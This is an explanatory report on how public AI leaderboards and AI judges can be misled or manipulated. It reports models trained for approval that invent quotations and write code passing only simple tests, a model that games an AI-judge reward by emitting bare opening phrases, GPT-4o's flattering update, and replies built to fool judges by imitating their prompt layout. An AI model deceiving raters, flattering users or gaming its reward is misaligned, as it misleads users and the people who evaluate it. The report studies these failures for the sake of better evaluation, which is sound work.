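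The researchers then hired 35 people for the reading task and ten engineering and computer science students for the programming task. On 250 questions per task, the raters judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They earned more for correct judgements and had three minutes for each reading question and ten minutes for each program.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
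|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the models' accuracy barely changed. After training, the reading models invented more believable evidence. One backed its wrong answer with made-up quotations about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and a rater accepted it because of the statistics. Their arguments were also less often self-contradictory. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the raters' tests but failed others.

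The researchers also trained models on correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The training method was the same, which suggests that the reward caused the difference.

The reading task was very hard for the raters. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly 15 minutes to read at a normal pace, but the raters had only three minutes. Even before the model was tuned, they were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Arena's voters are often in a similar position, since few will spend 15 minutes checking a response. However, they choose their own questions and may already know something about the subject.

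The models were also small and date from 2023. Newer studies of flattery cover much stronger models, but they measured what people liked, not how many errors people missed. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes that could mislead people, but the ones it does make may be harder to find, so the figures from 2024 are a poor guide to the size of the effect today.

### Tools, time and expertise

Wen and colleagues' results suggest that tools may not keep raters from being misled. The programming raters could run each program and write their own tests. After the model was trained, they spent slightly longer on each program, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Their error rate still rose by 14 points, and nine of the ten raters did worse. The model had learned to pass simple tests, which were the kind the raters wrote. A tool that ran many difficult tests would probably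 have caught more errors, because the answer key was based on such tests.

More time should help with the reading task. Its answer key came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so careful readers can find the correct answers. But nobody has repeated the experiment with different time limits, so how much time readers need is unknown.

On Compar:IA, bold text raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when people voted after a single message, but by only 3.1% when they voted after a longer conversation. The advantage of a varied vocabulary hardly changed. People who spend longer with a model may pay less attention to how its answers are formatted. However, people chose whether to continue, so those who voted later may have been different kinds of people or had different questions.

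The effect of expertise is also unclear, because the raters in both tasks had relevant experience and the researchers did not compare them with beginners or specialists. The researchers also tested a program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of a wrong answer. In earlier research, this method almost perfectly detected flaws deliberately trained into a model. On the models trained for approval, it did little better than guessing.

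### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described how relying on users' approval affected a real product. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

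OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early explanation. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the changes were made at the same time, the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the buttons.

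The tests before the release are more informative about rankings. OpenAI had given the new version to a small number of users, and their ratings, choices between paired responses and amount of use suggested that they liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

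A ranking based on votes would probably have favoured the update too, since it uses the same kind of evidence. People judging one response at a time may enjoy praise that becomes unpleasant or harmful over many conversations. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would be willing to block a release over a model's behaviour even when users' ratings were good.

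## Do AI judges remove the problem?

Using a language model as the judge gets rid of fake accounts and careless voters, but it also replaces a large crowd with one judge whose tendencies affect every score. Developers can usually study that judge for as long as they like.

Evaluators use AI judges mainly because they are fast and cheap. A new model usually needs weeks or even months to collect enough votes on Arena, according to *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024). If an AI judge instead compared 500 pairs of responses and read 2,000 tokens for each pair, the reading would cost between $0.15 and $5 at the April 2026 prices that *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists for 21 models. Other evaluators can also repeat the test later. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (International Network for Advanced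 AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) describes repeatable methods and comparison at scale as the point of automated scoring.

### From two responses to a win rate

AlpacaEval 2.0 shows how such a test works:

1. The model under test answers 805 prompts.
2. For each prompt, a program fills in a form with the prompt, the model's response, a response from a reference model and an instruction to choose the better one.
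3. The judge, a version of GPT-4, replies with the label of one response.
4. The program calculates how often the model won and adjusts the result for length.

ArenaHard works in a similar way, while MT-Bench has the judge grade each response out of ten.

The judge also repeats its mistakes, so they add up over many comparisons instead of cancelling out as random votes do. Norman and colleagues gave judges the same comparisons several times. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 0.992 for consistency, where 1 means identical verdicts. Of all 21 judges, it also had the strongest preference for one position on the page.

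A developer can exploit an AI judge's habits in private. It can try a hundred writing styles on the judge for a few dollars each and keep the one that wins most often, or use the judge's verdicts as the reward in training.

### The order of the responses

An evaluator can test an AI judge for order bias by showing it the same two responses twice, in opposite orders. If the judge picks the first response both times, its verdict depends on the order.

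In Norman and colleagues' tests on MT-Bench, 13 of the 21 judges chose the answer in each position between 45% and 55% of the time. Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. An even split can hide errors in both directions, so the researchers also counted how often swapping the order of the two answers changed the verdict. For the median judge, this happened in 9% of comparisons on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder test. The researchers had switched off the step-by-step reasoning that some of these models normally do, which may have affected the results.

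A judge that is barely affected by answer order on one task may be strongly affected on another. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no preference for either position on MT-Bench, but it had one of the most visible order effects in *Tampered ML* (2026), where judges had to choose between a sound research plan and one with a planted flaw. When it chose correctly in only one order, its explanation for that choice identified the flaw 92% of the time, so the order changed its verdict even though it could usually find the flaw.

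Judging summaries seems to be especially difficult. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that swapping the order of the summaries changed between 24% and 53% of verdicts across four judges that could not declare a tie. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries and favoured the second summary in 87% of those pairs. The same model had only a slight order bias on MT-Bench.

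### Longer answers

Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between length and winning, with correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They tested only one set of instructions and warn against assuming that the result holds elsewhere.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found a strong relation between an answer's length and how highly AI judges ranked it. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after allowing for which model wrote it and where it appeared in the list. Some of this may be deserved, because longer answers can be more complete and completeness was one of the five scoring criteria. But the paper also cites an experiment in which long responses kept their high scores even when paired with unrelated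 questions.

### A judge's own answers

The same study tested whether judges favour their own answers. Counting wins cannot settle this, because a strong model's answers should win often. Claude Opus 5 ranked its answers above those of its rivals 99.4% of the time, but the whole panel ranked them first overall. The researchers therefore compared different judges' rankings of the same answer:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

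On average, every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and averaged 1.22 overall. Each place means beating one more of seven rivals, so 1.22 places adds about 17 percentage points to a model's win rate. Between evenly matched models, that would be worth about 125 points of Arena score.

Hiding the models' names did not prevent this, and showing them reduced the effect by only 0.09 places. The cause is therefore probably something in the answers themselves, such as familiar wording or a shared opinion about treatment. A model that favors one drug will tend to recommend it and to rate other answers that recommend it highly. The doctors' review was incomplete, so the study does not show whether a model or its seven rivals judged an answer more accurately.

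In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the influence of wording by having ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, then score their own and one another's choices. Judges no longer favoured their own choices once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. This supports the idea that familiar wording causes much of the bias in ordinary tests.

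Labels still affected the scores. Choices averaged 4.9 out of 7 when the researchers labelled them "your own selection" and 4.5 when they labelled them as another model's, regardless of which model had made them. Product names had less effect in the medical study, perhaps because models do not always recognise their own names.

Judges also favour related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four older families of downloadable models and found that judges supported members of their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other judges did. Text from models in their own family was also easier for the judges to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found modest leniency of the same kind among Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

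### When the judge supplied the training data

Developers often train a small model on answers written by a stronger one. If the stronger model then judges the smaller one, it is grading an imitation of its own work. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each wrote answers to 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three strong models then judged the copies.

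The researchers measured how far a trainee's win rate under the judge that had taught it exceeded its average win rate under two judges, as a percentage of that average. If a trainee won 60% of comparisons under its own judge and 40% under the other, the average would be 50%, and the 10-point excess would be 20% of that average.

| Judges compared | Excess, smaller trainee | Excess, larger trainee |
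|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The last row does not prove that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were fair. If they like the same style, each would favour the other's trainee as much as its own, and the measure would be near zero.

The bias grew with the share of training data that came from the judge. Outsiders would struggle to correct for it, because most developers do not disclose what they train on.

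### Replies that fool the judge

Zheng and colleagues showed in 2024 that a program could win with GPT-4 as the judge even though it returned the same non-answer to every prompt.

| Test | Constant reply | Best real model listed |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 86.5% | 78.5% |
| ArenaHard | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | 9.55 out of 10 | 8.96 out of 10 |

Replies that only praised themselves or asked to win had win rates below 1%. The successful reply imitated the layout of the judge's form, so GPT-4 confused part of the reply with the evaluator's text. The researchers improved this reply by testing variations on GPT-4 with public prompts. They did not need the prompts used in the three tests, so keeping those prompts secret would not have stopped them. AlpacaEval's correction for length raised the reply's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5% because the reply was short.

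Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a simpler weakness by accident. They were training a model with an AI judge's verdicts as the reward when the model stopped solving problems and wrote only short opening phrases, which the judge kept marking as correct.

The team then gave a range of judges a question, the correct answer and a reply that contained only a blank space, a punctuation mark or an opening phrase. The reply most often marked correct differed from judge to judge. On questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B marked a single comma correct 79.7% of the time, and GPT-4o did the same for the phrase "Thought process:" 28.9% of the time. The highest rates for the newer judges were much lower, at 4.1% for Claude 4 and 3.4% for OpenAI's o1, although o1 marked one phrase correct 10.8% of the time on another set of questions.

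These judges checked each reply against a known answer. An empty reply might do worse when compared directly with a real one. Still, the result shows that an answer key is not enough if the judge applying it is unreliable.

After the researchers added 20,000 opening sentences, labelled as wrong, to a judge's training data, it accepted almost none of the empty replies and still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers. But training against known tricks may not protect against new ones. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks, describes a different trick in which inserting characters into words keeps a judge from recognising harmful content. The constant-reply and empty-reply experiments used judges released by mid-2025, so they do not show how easily the leading models of late 2026 can be fooled.

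### Agreement with people

Evaluators usually defend an AI judge by showing that it agrees with human judges. Norman and colleagues tested this on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, and on JudgeBench, where the labels mark which response is correct. The figures exclude comparisons labeled as ties.

| Judge | Agrees with human preference | Picks the correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |
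| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |

All five judges agree with people about equally often, but two of them are much worse at recognising a correct answer. An evaluator who looked only at human agreement could choose Llama 3.3, which picks the correct response about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for guessing. The best judges' results on JudgeBench are encouraging for AI judging, at least for questions that have a correct answer.

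Norman and colleagues warn that raw agreement with people makes AI judges look better than they are. On MT-Bench, judges with 85% agreement had a kappa of only about 0.48. The researchers attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it. If judges chose between two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, which the 85% figure excludes and kappa seems to include. The judges often agree with people about which response is better, but less often about whether the two are tied.

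Even perfect agreement with people would not prove that an AI judge is right. Suppose the more polished response is also the correct one in 70 of 100 pairs. If people and the judge always choose the more polished response, they will agree every time and be wrong in 30 pairs. A judge can easily learn this bias from people, because its training probably included human preferences, and people reward polish as well as accuracy.

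The problem persists even when the raters are experts. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues collected 26,804 comparisons of medical responses from more than 736 clinicians, who also rated the responses for safety. Some models that ranked highly on preference had substantial rates of clinically meaningful failures. An AI judge that copied these clinicians' preferences perfectly would also rank those models highly.

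### TASTE, a test of expert judgement

Agreement falls sharply when the task requires professional judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI models to choose between AI safety research proposals. Ten researchers in the field had scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before these discussions, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time.

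Baig and colleagues then kept pairs in which one researcher felt strongly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. After they limited how often any proposal could appear, 92 pairs remained. They estimated that other experts would agree with these labels 77% of the time. A stricter comparison gave 83% but covered only 50 pairs.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the 92 pairs, and the lowest score was about 41%. A model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's overall score could be partly luck, especially since it was the highest of 19.

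Fable 5 matched 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions. This implies that it matched only about a quarter of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. The models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, even though they had seen the instructions telling the experts not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question, the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

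More capable models were not always better judges. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on general tests of completing tasks independently, but both scored near chance on TASTE.

The test is a limited measure of good judgement. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* argued that neither side had enough time, since the experts spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. The labels are also only the experts' preferences. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research, so a model that disagreed with the experts may sometimes have been right.

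### Remedies

The simplest remedy for position bias is to show each pair in both orders and count a tie if the two verdicts conflict. This stops a judge that always chooses the first response from helping either model, but it requires twice as many judgements and discards information. In Awuni and colleagues' study, 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the order changed, more than the 50% expected from coin tosses, so over half the comparisons became ties. Swapping also does not remove any bias towards length or familiar wording.

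Using several judges can dilute one judge's bias. In the medical study, one judge's preference of 1.22 places would shift an answer's average rank across eight judges by only about 0.15 places. That could still change a close result. GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth with an average rank of 4.30, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 4.39. Without each model's rankings of its own answers, the averages are about 4.67 for Sol and 4.47 for Sonnet, which reverses their order. An evaluator should therefore exclude a model from judging its own answers, and preferably those of closely related models.

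The choice of judges still matters. Awuni and colleagues found that switching from a panel balanced between families to a different panel altered 18.5% of results. A panel also can't correct a bias that all its members share. Asking one judge repeatedly and taking the majority verdict helps even less, and Zhao, Liu and colleagues found that it did not reliably stop empty replies. Close rankings also stay fragile. In the AI-judged data that Oyarhoseini and colleagues audited, adding 21 well-chosen verdicts to nearly 50,000 changed the leader.

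Detailed scoring rules do little to reduce self-preference. In the medical study, self-preference averaged 1.22 places with five written criteria and 1.26 places without them. Rules can help a judge understand the task, and most models did better on TASTE when they saw the experts' scoring guide. But the judges' fixation on the research question shows that they do not always follow the guide.

Keeping the judge secret would make it harder for a developer to tune responses to it. The constant reply succeeded partly because of repeated trials on GPT-4. But secrecy would also prevent outsiders from repeating the test or checking the judge for bias, and it may offer limited protection, since a developer could practise on a related model with similar preferences. Changing the judge regularly would make old tricks less useful, but scores from different judges would not be directly comparable.

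People can check a sample of the verdicts. Anyone who read one of the constant replies would have seen that it did not answer the question. Subtle biases take more work to detect. Measuring how often a judge agrees with people to within 5 percentage points takes about 400 comparisons, and people's own judgments may not provide a clear standard. Awuni and colleagues had three researchers label 400 pairs and excluded one researcher's labels for poor quality. The other two researchers agreed on 266 pairs.

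Norman and colleagues recommend checking a judge against both human preferences and correct answers, swapping the order of responses, and repeating each test at least three times. Questions with correct answers can reveal that a judge rewards convincing mistakes, but not whether it is good at judging writing that has no correct answer, such as condolence letters.

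## Have public rankings been manipulated in practice, and who would gain?

Researchers have moved models many places up and down copies of Arena's data, but they have documented much less on live rankings.

| Method | In simulation | On a live ranking or a real test |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest votes | Gains of up to 20 places | Arena knew of no attempts in January 2025 |
| Private testing | About 11 points from luck with 50 equal versions | Meta tested 27 versions before one launch |
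| Clones | Some models rose seven places or more | Researchers entered two identical models, which scored 17 points apart |
| Entering a model that hurts a rival | Gains of up to 15 places | Tested only in simulation |
| Choosing prompts | Gains of up to 15 places | Tested only in simulation |
| Entering a version tuned for voters | – | Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place |
| Replies that fool an AI judge | – | Researchers' constant reply beat the best listed models on three tests |

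The Maverick case, which involved no dishonest votes, is the clearest example of a developer gaining a high public ranking with a model it had not released to the public.

### Vote rigging

In a note in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its rankings. This is weak evidence that nobody had tried, because hired voters can be hard to tell from honest ones.

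Arena has not published what its filter for abnormal votes has caught, so it is unclear whether anyone has rigged votes since January 2025.

Odd movements in a public ranking can't show on their own whether someone manipulated it, because ranks also change for innocent reasons. Fleisig and colleagues found that 42% of models in their Arena data gained at least one place from the presence of a single other model. If a model climbed overnight, an observer would have to rule out the addition of a new model before suspecting the voters.

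### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download. The launch announcement, which Willison quotes, advertised "an experimental chat version" with a score of 1,417 on LMArena. This version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

The version of Maverick that people downloaded was not the experimental version used in LMArena's battles, and users soon noticed that it lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled style. LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of those battles. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental version's responses were consistently longer and more heavily formatted.

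The ranked model's full name, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", indicated that it was experimental, but Meta did not explain that the score belonged to a different model from the one it was giving away. LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. When The Verge asked about the difference, Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat.

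LMArena mainly blamed Meta. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, it wrote that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect" and that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model for human preference. LMArena promised to update its policies and rank the downloadable version too.

That version did much worse, ranking below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for months, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The article reproduces a user's post of 11 April that put this version in 32nd place.

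Luck can explain only a small part of a 30-place drop. Picking the luckiest of 27 equally good versions would raise a model about six places at the top of Arena's November 2026 table. Most of the drop must come from real differences between the two versions. Voters liked the experimental one better, and they probably voted honestly.

But nobody has shown that the experimental version was less accurate. The two versions may have differed in substance as well as style, and the published battles did not compare them with each other. The episode is good evidence that a developer can gain many places by tuning a model for conversation, but it doesn't show how many of those places came from emoji and headings.

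LMArena ranked the downloadable version of Maverick separately, which showed readers that it differed from the version already ranked. The "provisional" label LMArena introduced in May 2025 would not have shown this.

The strongest later admission came from Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, who had been at the company for more than a decade. He told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit." According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results" and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, lost confidence in everyone involved.

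These remarks fit what happened on Arena, but they refer to benchmarks in general. A developer can just as easily submit a special version of a model to a test with an answer key. However, if the released model is downloadable, anyone who has it can rerun the test and compare the scores, whereas on Arena the platform had to add the released model and wait for people to vote. When a company offers its model only through its own service, rerunning the test may not help either, because outsiders can't check which version they are using.

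### A place worth advertising

Other developers also publicize their ranks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena rankings when they launch models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Alibaba's cloud division announced in 2025 that its Qwen2.5-Max model had secured top places. Advertising a high rank shows that developers expect customers to care about it, though it is not evidence of manipulation.

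An image model from Google illustrates how much a good showing on Arena might be worth. It appeared there under the codename Nano Banana before its release, and visitors were soon talking about it. Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, which summarises an interview with Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, credits that moment with changing Google's market share overnight and moving billions of dollars in stock value. Angelopoulos has an interest in making Arena sound influential, and a very good image model would have attracted attention without Arena.

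Publicity also magnifies small differences in score, because only one company can advertise first place, however narrow its lead.

### When every developer tunes for the test

If first place is worth this much, developers have to consider what their rivals will do. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) treats tuning for a benchmark as a game between developers. Each developer can spend money on post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a large body of text, to raise its model's score.

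Such a contest may never reach a stable outcome. For example, suppose model A would score 70 on an exam without special tuning and model B would score 68. Each extra point costs $1 million, and first place is worth $5 million to either developer.

1. B's developer buys 3 points, and B leads by 71 to 70.
2. A's developer buys 2 points, and A leads by 72 to 71.
3. B's developer would have to buy 5 points to lead again. That would cost as much as first place is worth, so it stops tuning.
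4. A's developer no longer needs its 2 points and saves the money. B's developer now has a reason to start again.

Whatever the two budgets are, at least one developer wants to change its own, and the budgets keep moving in a cycle. The weaker model leads at some points in this cycle, so someone who looks at the ranking on a given day can't tell whether the leading model is better or just better tuned to the exam. Real developers can't adjust their budgets this quickly, and some of what they buy may be useful outside the exam.

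One proposed remedy is for the evaluator to give every model the same training on the test's kind of task before testing it. Suppose that models A and B would score 70 and 68 without any such training, and that the training adds 6 points, less any gain the developer has already made by tuning for the test. A then scores 76 and B scores 74, whatever their developers did beforehand, so neither developer benefits from tuning and the better model ranks higher. The example assumes that all models benefit equally from the training, which may not be true of real models.

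The remedy would be harder to apply to votes. Arena could train each model on past votes before showing it to visitors, and this would probably have removed much of the experimental Maverick's advantage over rivals that had not tuned for chat. But such training rewards whatever voters like, without the check on correctness that an answer key provides. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training on Arena votes made a model's wrong answers more convincing. Training every model this way would therefore make the ranking fairer to developers but make the models' responses less reliable.

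Arena would also need permission to train models that companies keep closed, and it would have to pay for the training. It would then be ranking altered copies that nobody outside Arena uses, which is the problem the Maverick episode exposed.

### Betting on first place

People outside the AI companies can also profit from a model's rank through prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, where people buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 87 cents means traders put the chance at about 87%.

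Both markets have used Arena to settle bets. Kalshi's market on the best AI model, measured by the LMArena ranking, opened in November 2024 (Hiner, 2025, *Prediction markets*). By August 2025, trading on AI across such markets had reached about $20 million a month, and one trader had made $10,000 (Raab, 2025, *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses*).

Tiny differences can decide the bets. On Polymarket, people could bet on which model would be best on 20 June 2026. The rules for that market, listed in Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20*, used alphabetical order as the final tiebreaker. Another market was on whether the next Claude Mythos model would enter Arena's ranking with a score of at least 1,530, so a single point could have decided it.

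Whether rigging such a bet could be profitable depends on the size of the market. An attacker would need roughly 40,000 battles to close the 7-point lead that Gemini 4 Carbon held in November 2026. At a minute per battle and $10 an hour, that would cost about $6,700 in wages.

In June 2026, traders in a market with $1.81 million of trading put the chance that Anthropic would have the best model at the end of the month at 87%. A share betting against Anthropic would have cost about 13 cents and made a profit of about 87 cents if Anthropic failed. At that price, an attacker could have spent about $1,000 on 7,700 shares and, if the bet succeeded, made enough to cover $6,700 in wages. The market for 20 June had only about $8,000 of trading across the four options that Polymarket Explorer listed, so an attacker would have struggled to cover the same wages there.

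The larger market is less attractive than this suggests. Its $1.81 million is the total value of past trades, not the money still available to win, and buying thousands of shares would have raised their price. The attacker would also have to get past Arena's defences, and would lose the wages and the stake if the attack failed. Still, a bettor needs a false lead to last only until the market settles, while a developer needs it to last long enough to impress customers.

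People can also bet on rankings that aren't based on votes. Kalshi has a market on the coding scores of LiveBench, a test with an answer key and regularly rewritten questions. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that this market will settle on 31 December 2026 and ignore any correction to the ranking after that date. Gamblers can want a particular result from either kind of ranking, but they can't influence LiveBench's by voting.

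Developers see the scores of their unreleased models before the public does, so an employee with access to those scores could bet on a strong launch in advance. This would be a misuse of private information rather than manipulation, and the ranking would stay accurate.

### Arena's customers are also its contestants

Arena sells a service to the companies it ranks. It launched AI Evaluations in September 2025 to give developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with its visitors. The Next Web reports that customers pay according to how much they use, so the income is less predictable than subscription income.

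Arena's annualised revenue (recent income projected over a full year) rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026. On 8 October 2026 the company announced that it had raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the round, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

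Arena has a conflict of interest because it earns money from the developers whose models it ranks. It could favour a customer without selling places or inventing votes, because it decides how often each model appears, which votes to discard, which features of style to correct for and which version of a table visitors see first. Reasonable people disagree about all of these choices, so one that helped a large customer could look like an ordinary technical decision. Staff could also favour customers without meaning to.

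Paying customers might gain an advantage even if Arena treated every developer alike and every vote were honest. A company that buys detailed analyses of what Arena's visitors like can use them to train a model that those visitors will vote for. A university laboratory might not be able to afford the analyses.

Arena replies that the ranking is separate from its business. In the interview that Latent Space summarises, Angelopoulos called the public leaderboard "a charity" and said that developers cannot pay to add or remove a model. Angelopoulos also described the site as "free and independent" in *$100M in eight months*, a letter to Arena's visitors, and said that the revenue had built a durable business around its mission. The site is expensive to run because Arena pays for the models' responses in millions of free conversations.

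Arena also has a commercial reason to be fair. Its customers compete with one another, and most would have little use for a ranking they thought a rival had bought. This incentive protects against obvious favouritism better than against small advantages that nobody can see. Competition would add some pressure, but according to The Next Web, Arena has had no direct competitor since Yupp, a similar start-up, closed in March 2026. Scale's Showdown and France's Compar:IA also collect votes, but developers advertise their Arena ranks far more widely.

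Neither the revenue nor the valuation is evidence that Arena has favoured a customer. To test for favouritism, outsiders would need to know which developers pay and how much, and check whether rule changes tended to help those developers. They would also need the votes, but Arena promises in its 2026 rules to release only a fraction of them.

The conflict now extends to safety. With the October funding, Arena introduced a ranking of how often models take actions that users did not request, attribute facts to the wrong source or falsely report that they have finished a task. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Arena as arguing that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use. In the first version, several OpenAI models ranked near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable was ninth. A false report of finished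 work is easier to check than a preference between two letters, so outsiders could verify this ranking more easily if Arena published the underlying cases.

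## What would a reliable ranking of general-purpose models require?

A reliable ranking would come out much the same if someone else repeated it, and it would measure what its readers think it measures, which researchers call validity. Most of the defences described so far, such as limits on votes and rules against clones, protect only repeatability. A platform could block every dishonest vote and still mislead readers who take "first place" to mean "most accurate".

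### Stating the claim

An evaluator should write down what the ranking claims, and about whom, before collecting any votes. Similar-sounding claims need very different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Visitors to this site prefer A's responses to B's | Honest votes from the site's visitors |
| British adults prefer A's responses | Votes from people who resemble British adults |
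| A's responses contain fewer errors | Checks of the facts in both models' responses |
| People do better work with A | A trial that assigns people to A or B at random |

Arena's main text table is evidence for the first claim, but a company choosing a chatbot for its staff usually cares more about the last two. Once the claim is written down, the evaluator knows whom to recruit and which prompts to use, and critics know what result would prove the ranking wrong.

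Narrower claims have fewer votes to support them. Arena has gone some way towards narrower claims with its eight occupational tables and a table for expert-level prompts, which Arena says make up only 5.5% of all prompts. If those prompts also receive 5.5% of the votes, the confidence intervals on the expert table will be about four times as wide as on the main one, so an uncertainty of 4 points either way becomes about 17. Harder prompts partly make up for this by pushing the models' scores further apart.

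These tables classify requests without regard to who makes them. A question about eviction counts as legal whether a lawyer or a worried tenant asks it, though the two may want different answers.

### Choosing the judges

People in an open crowd submit their own problems to the site and know what they wanted from the answer. A known panel is easier to check, because the evaluator can verify each member's background, have several members compare the same pair of responses, and drop anyone who fails a test question.

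An evaluator who knows who the judges are can also correct for a mix of judges that doesn't match the people the ranking is meant for. Suppose 70% of a site's voters are under 35, but only 40% of the intended audience is. Model A wins 56% of battles among younger voters and 44% among older ones. On the site, A wins 52.4% of battles and ranks first. When the evaluator weights the two age groups to match the audience, A wins 48.8% and ranks second. The organisers of HUMAINE, a ranking built from 23,404 paid participants, could make this kind of correction because they had recorded everyone's age. Arena's operators can't do the same for anonymous visitors.

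The main drawback of a panel is its price. If each comparison costs $2 in wages, ranking 50 models with 3,000 votes each takes 75,000 comparisons and costs $150,000. Those scores would be uncertain by about 12 points either way. Reducing the uncertainty to 3 points would take about 50,000 votes per model and cost $2.5 million. Paid panels are therefore affordable for finding large differences between models, but not for distinguishing closely ranked models at the top of Arena.

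Expert panels work best when the evaluator can define what the experts should look for, as in the ratings of emotional support described earlier. But experts don't always penalise the failures that matter most, as the clinicians' preferences showed.

One of the best examples of an expert panel is OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), which covers 44 occupations. Professionals set tasks from their own work, and others in the same occupation compare a model's finished product with a human expert's without being told which is which. A good result has an unusually clear meaning, which is that people who do the job for a living would accept or prefer the model's work. GDPval doesn't cover the back-and-forth that makes up much of ordinary chatbot use.

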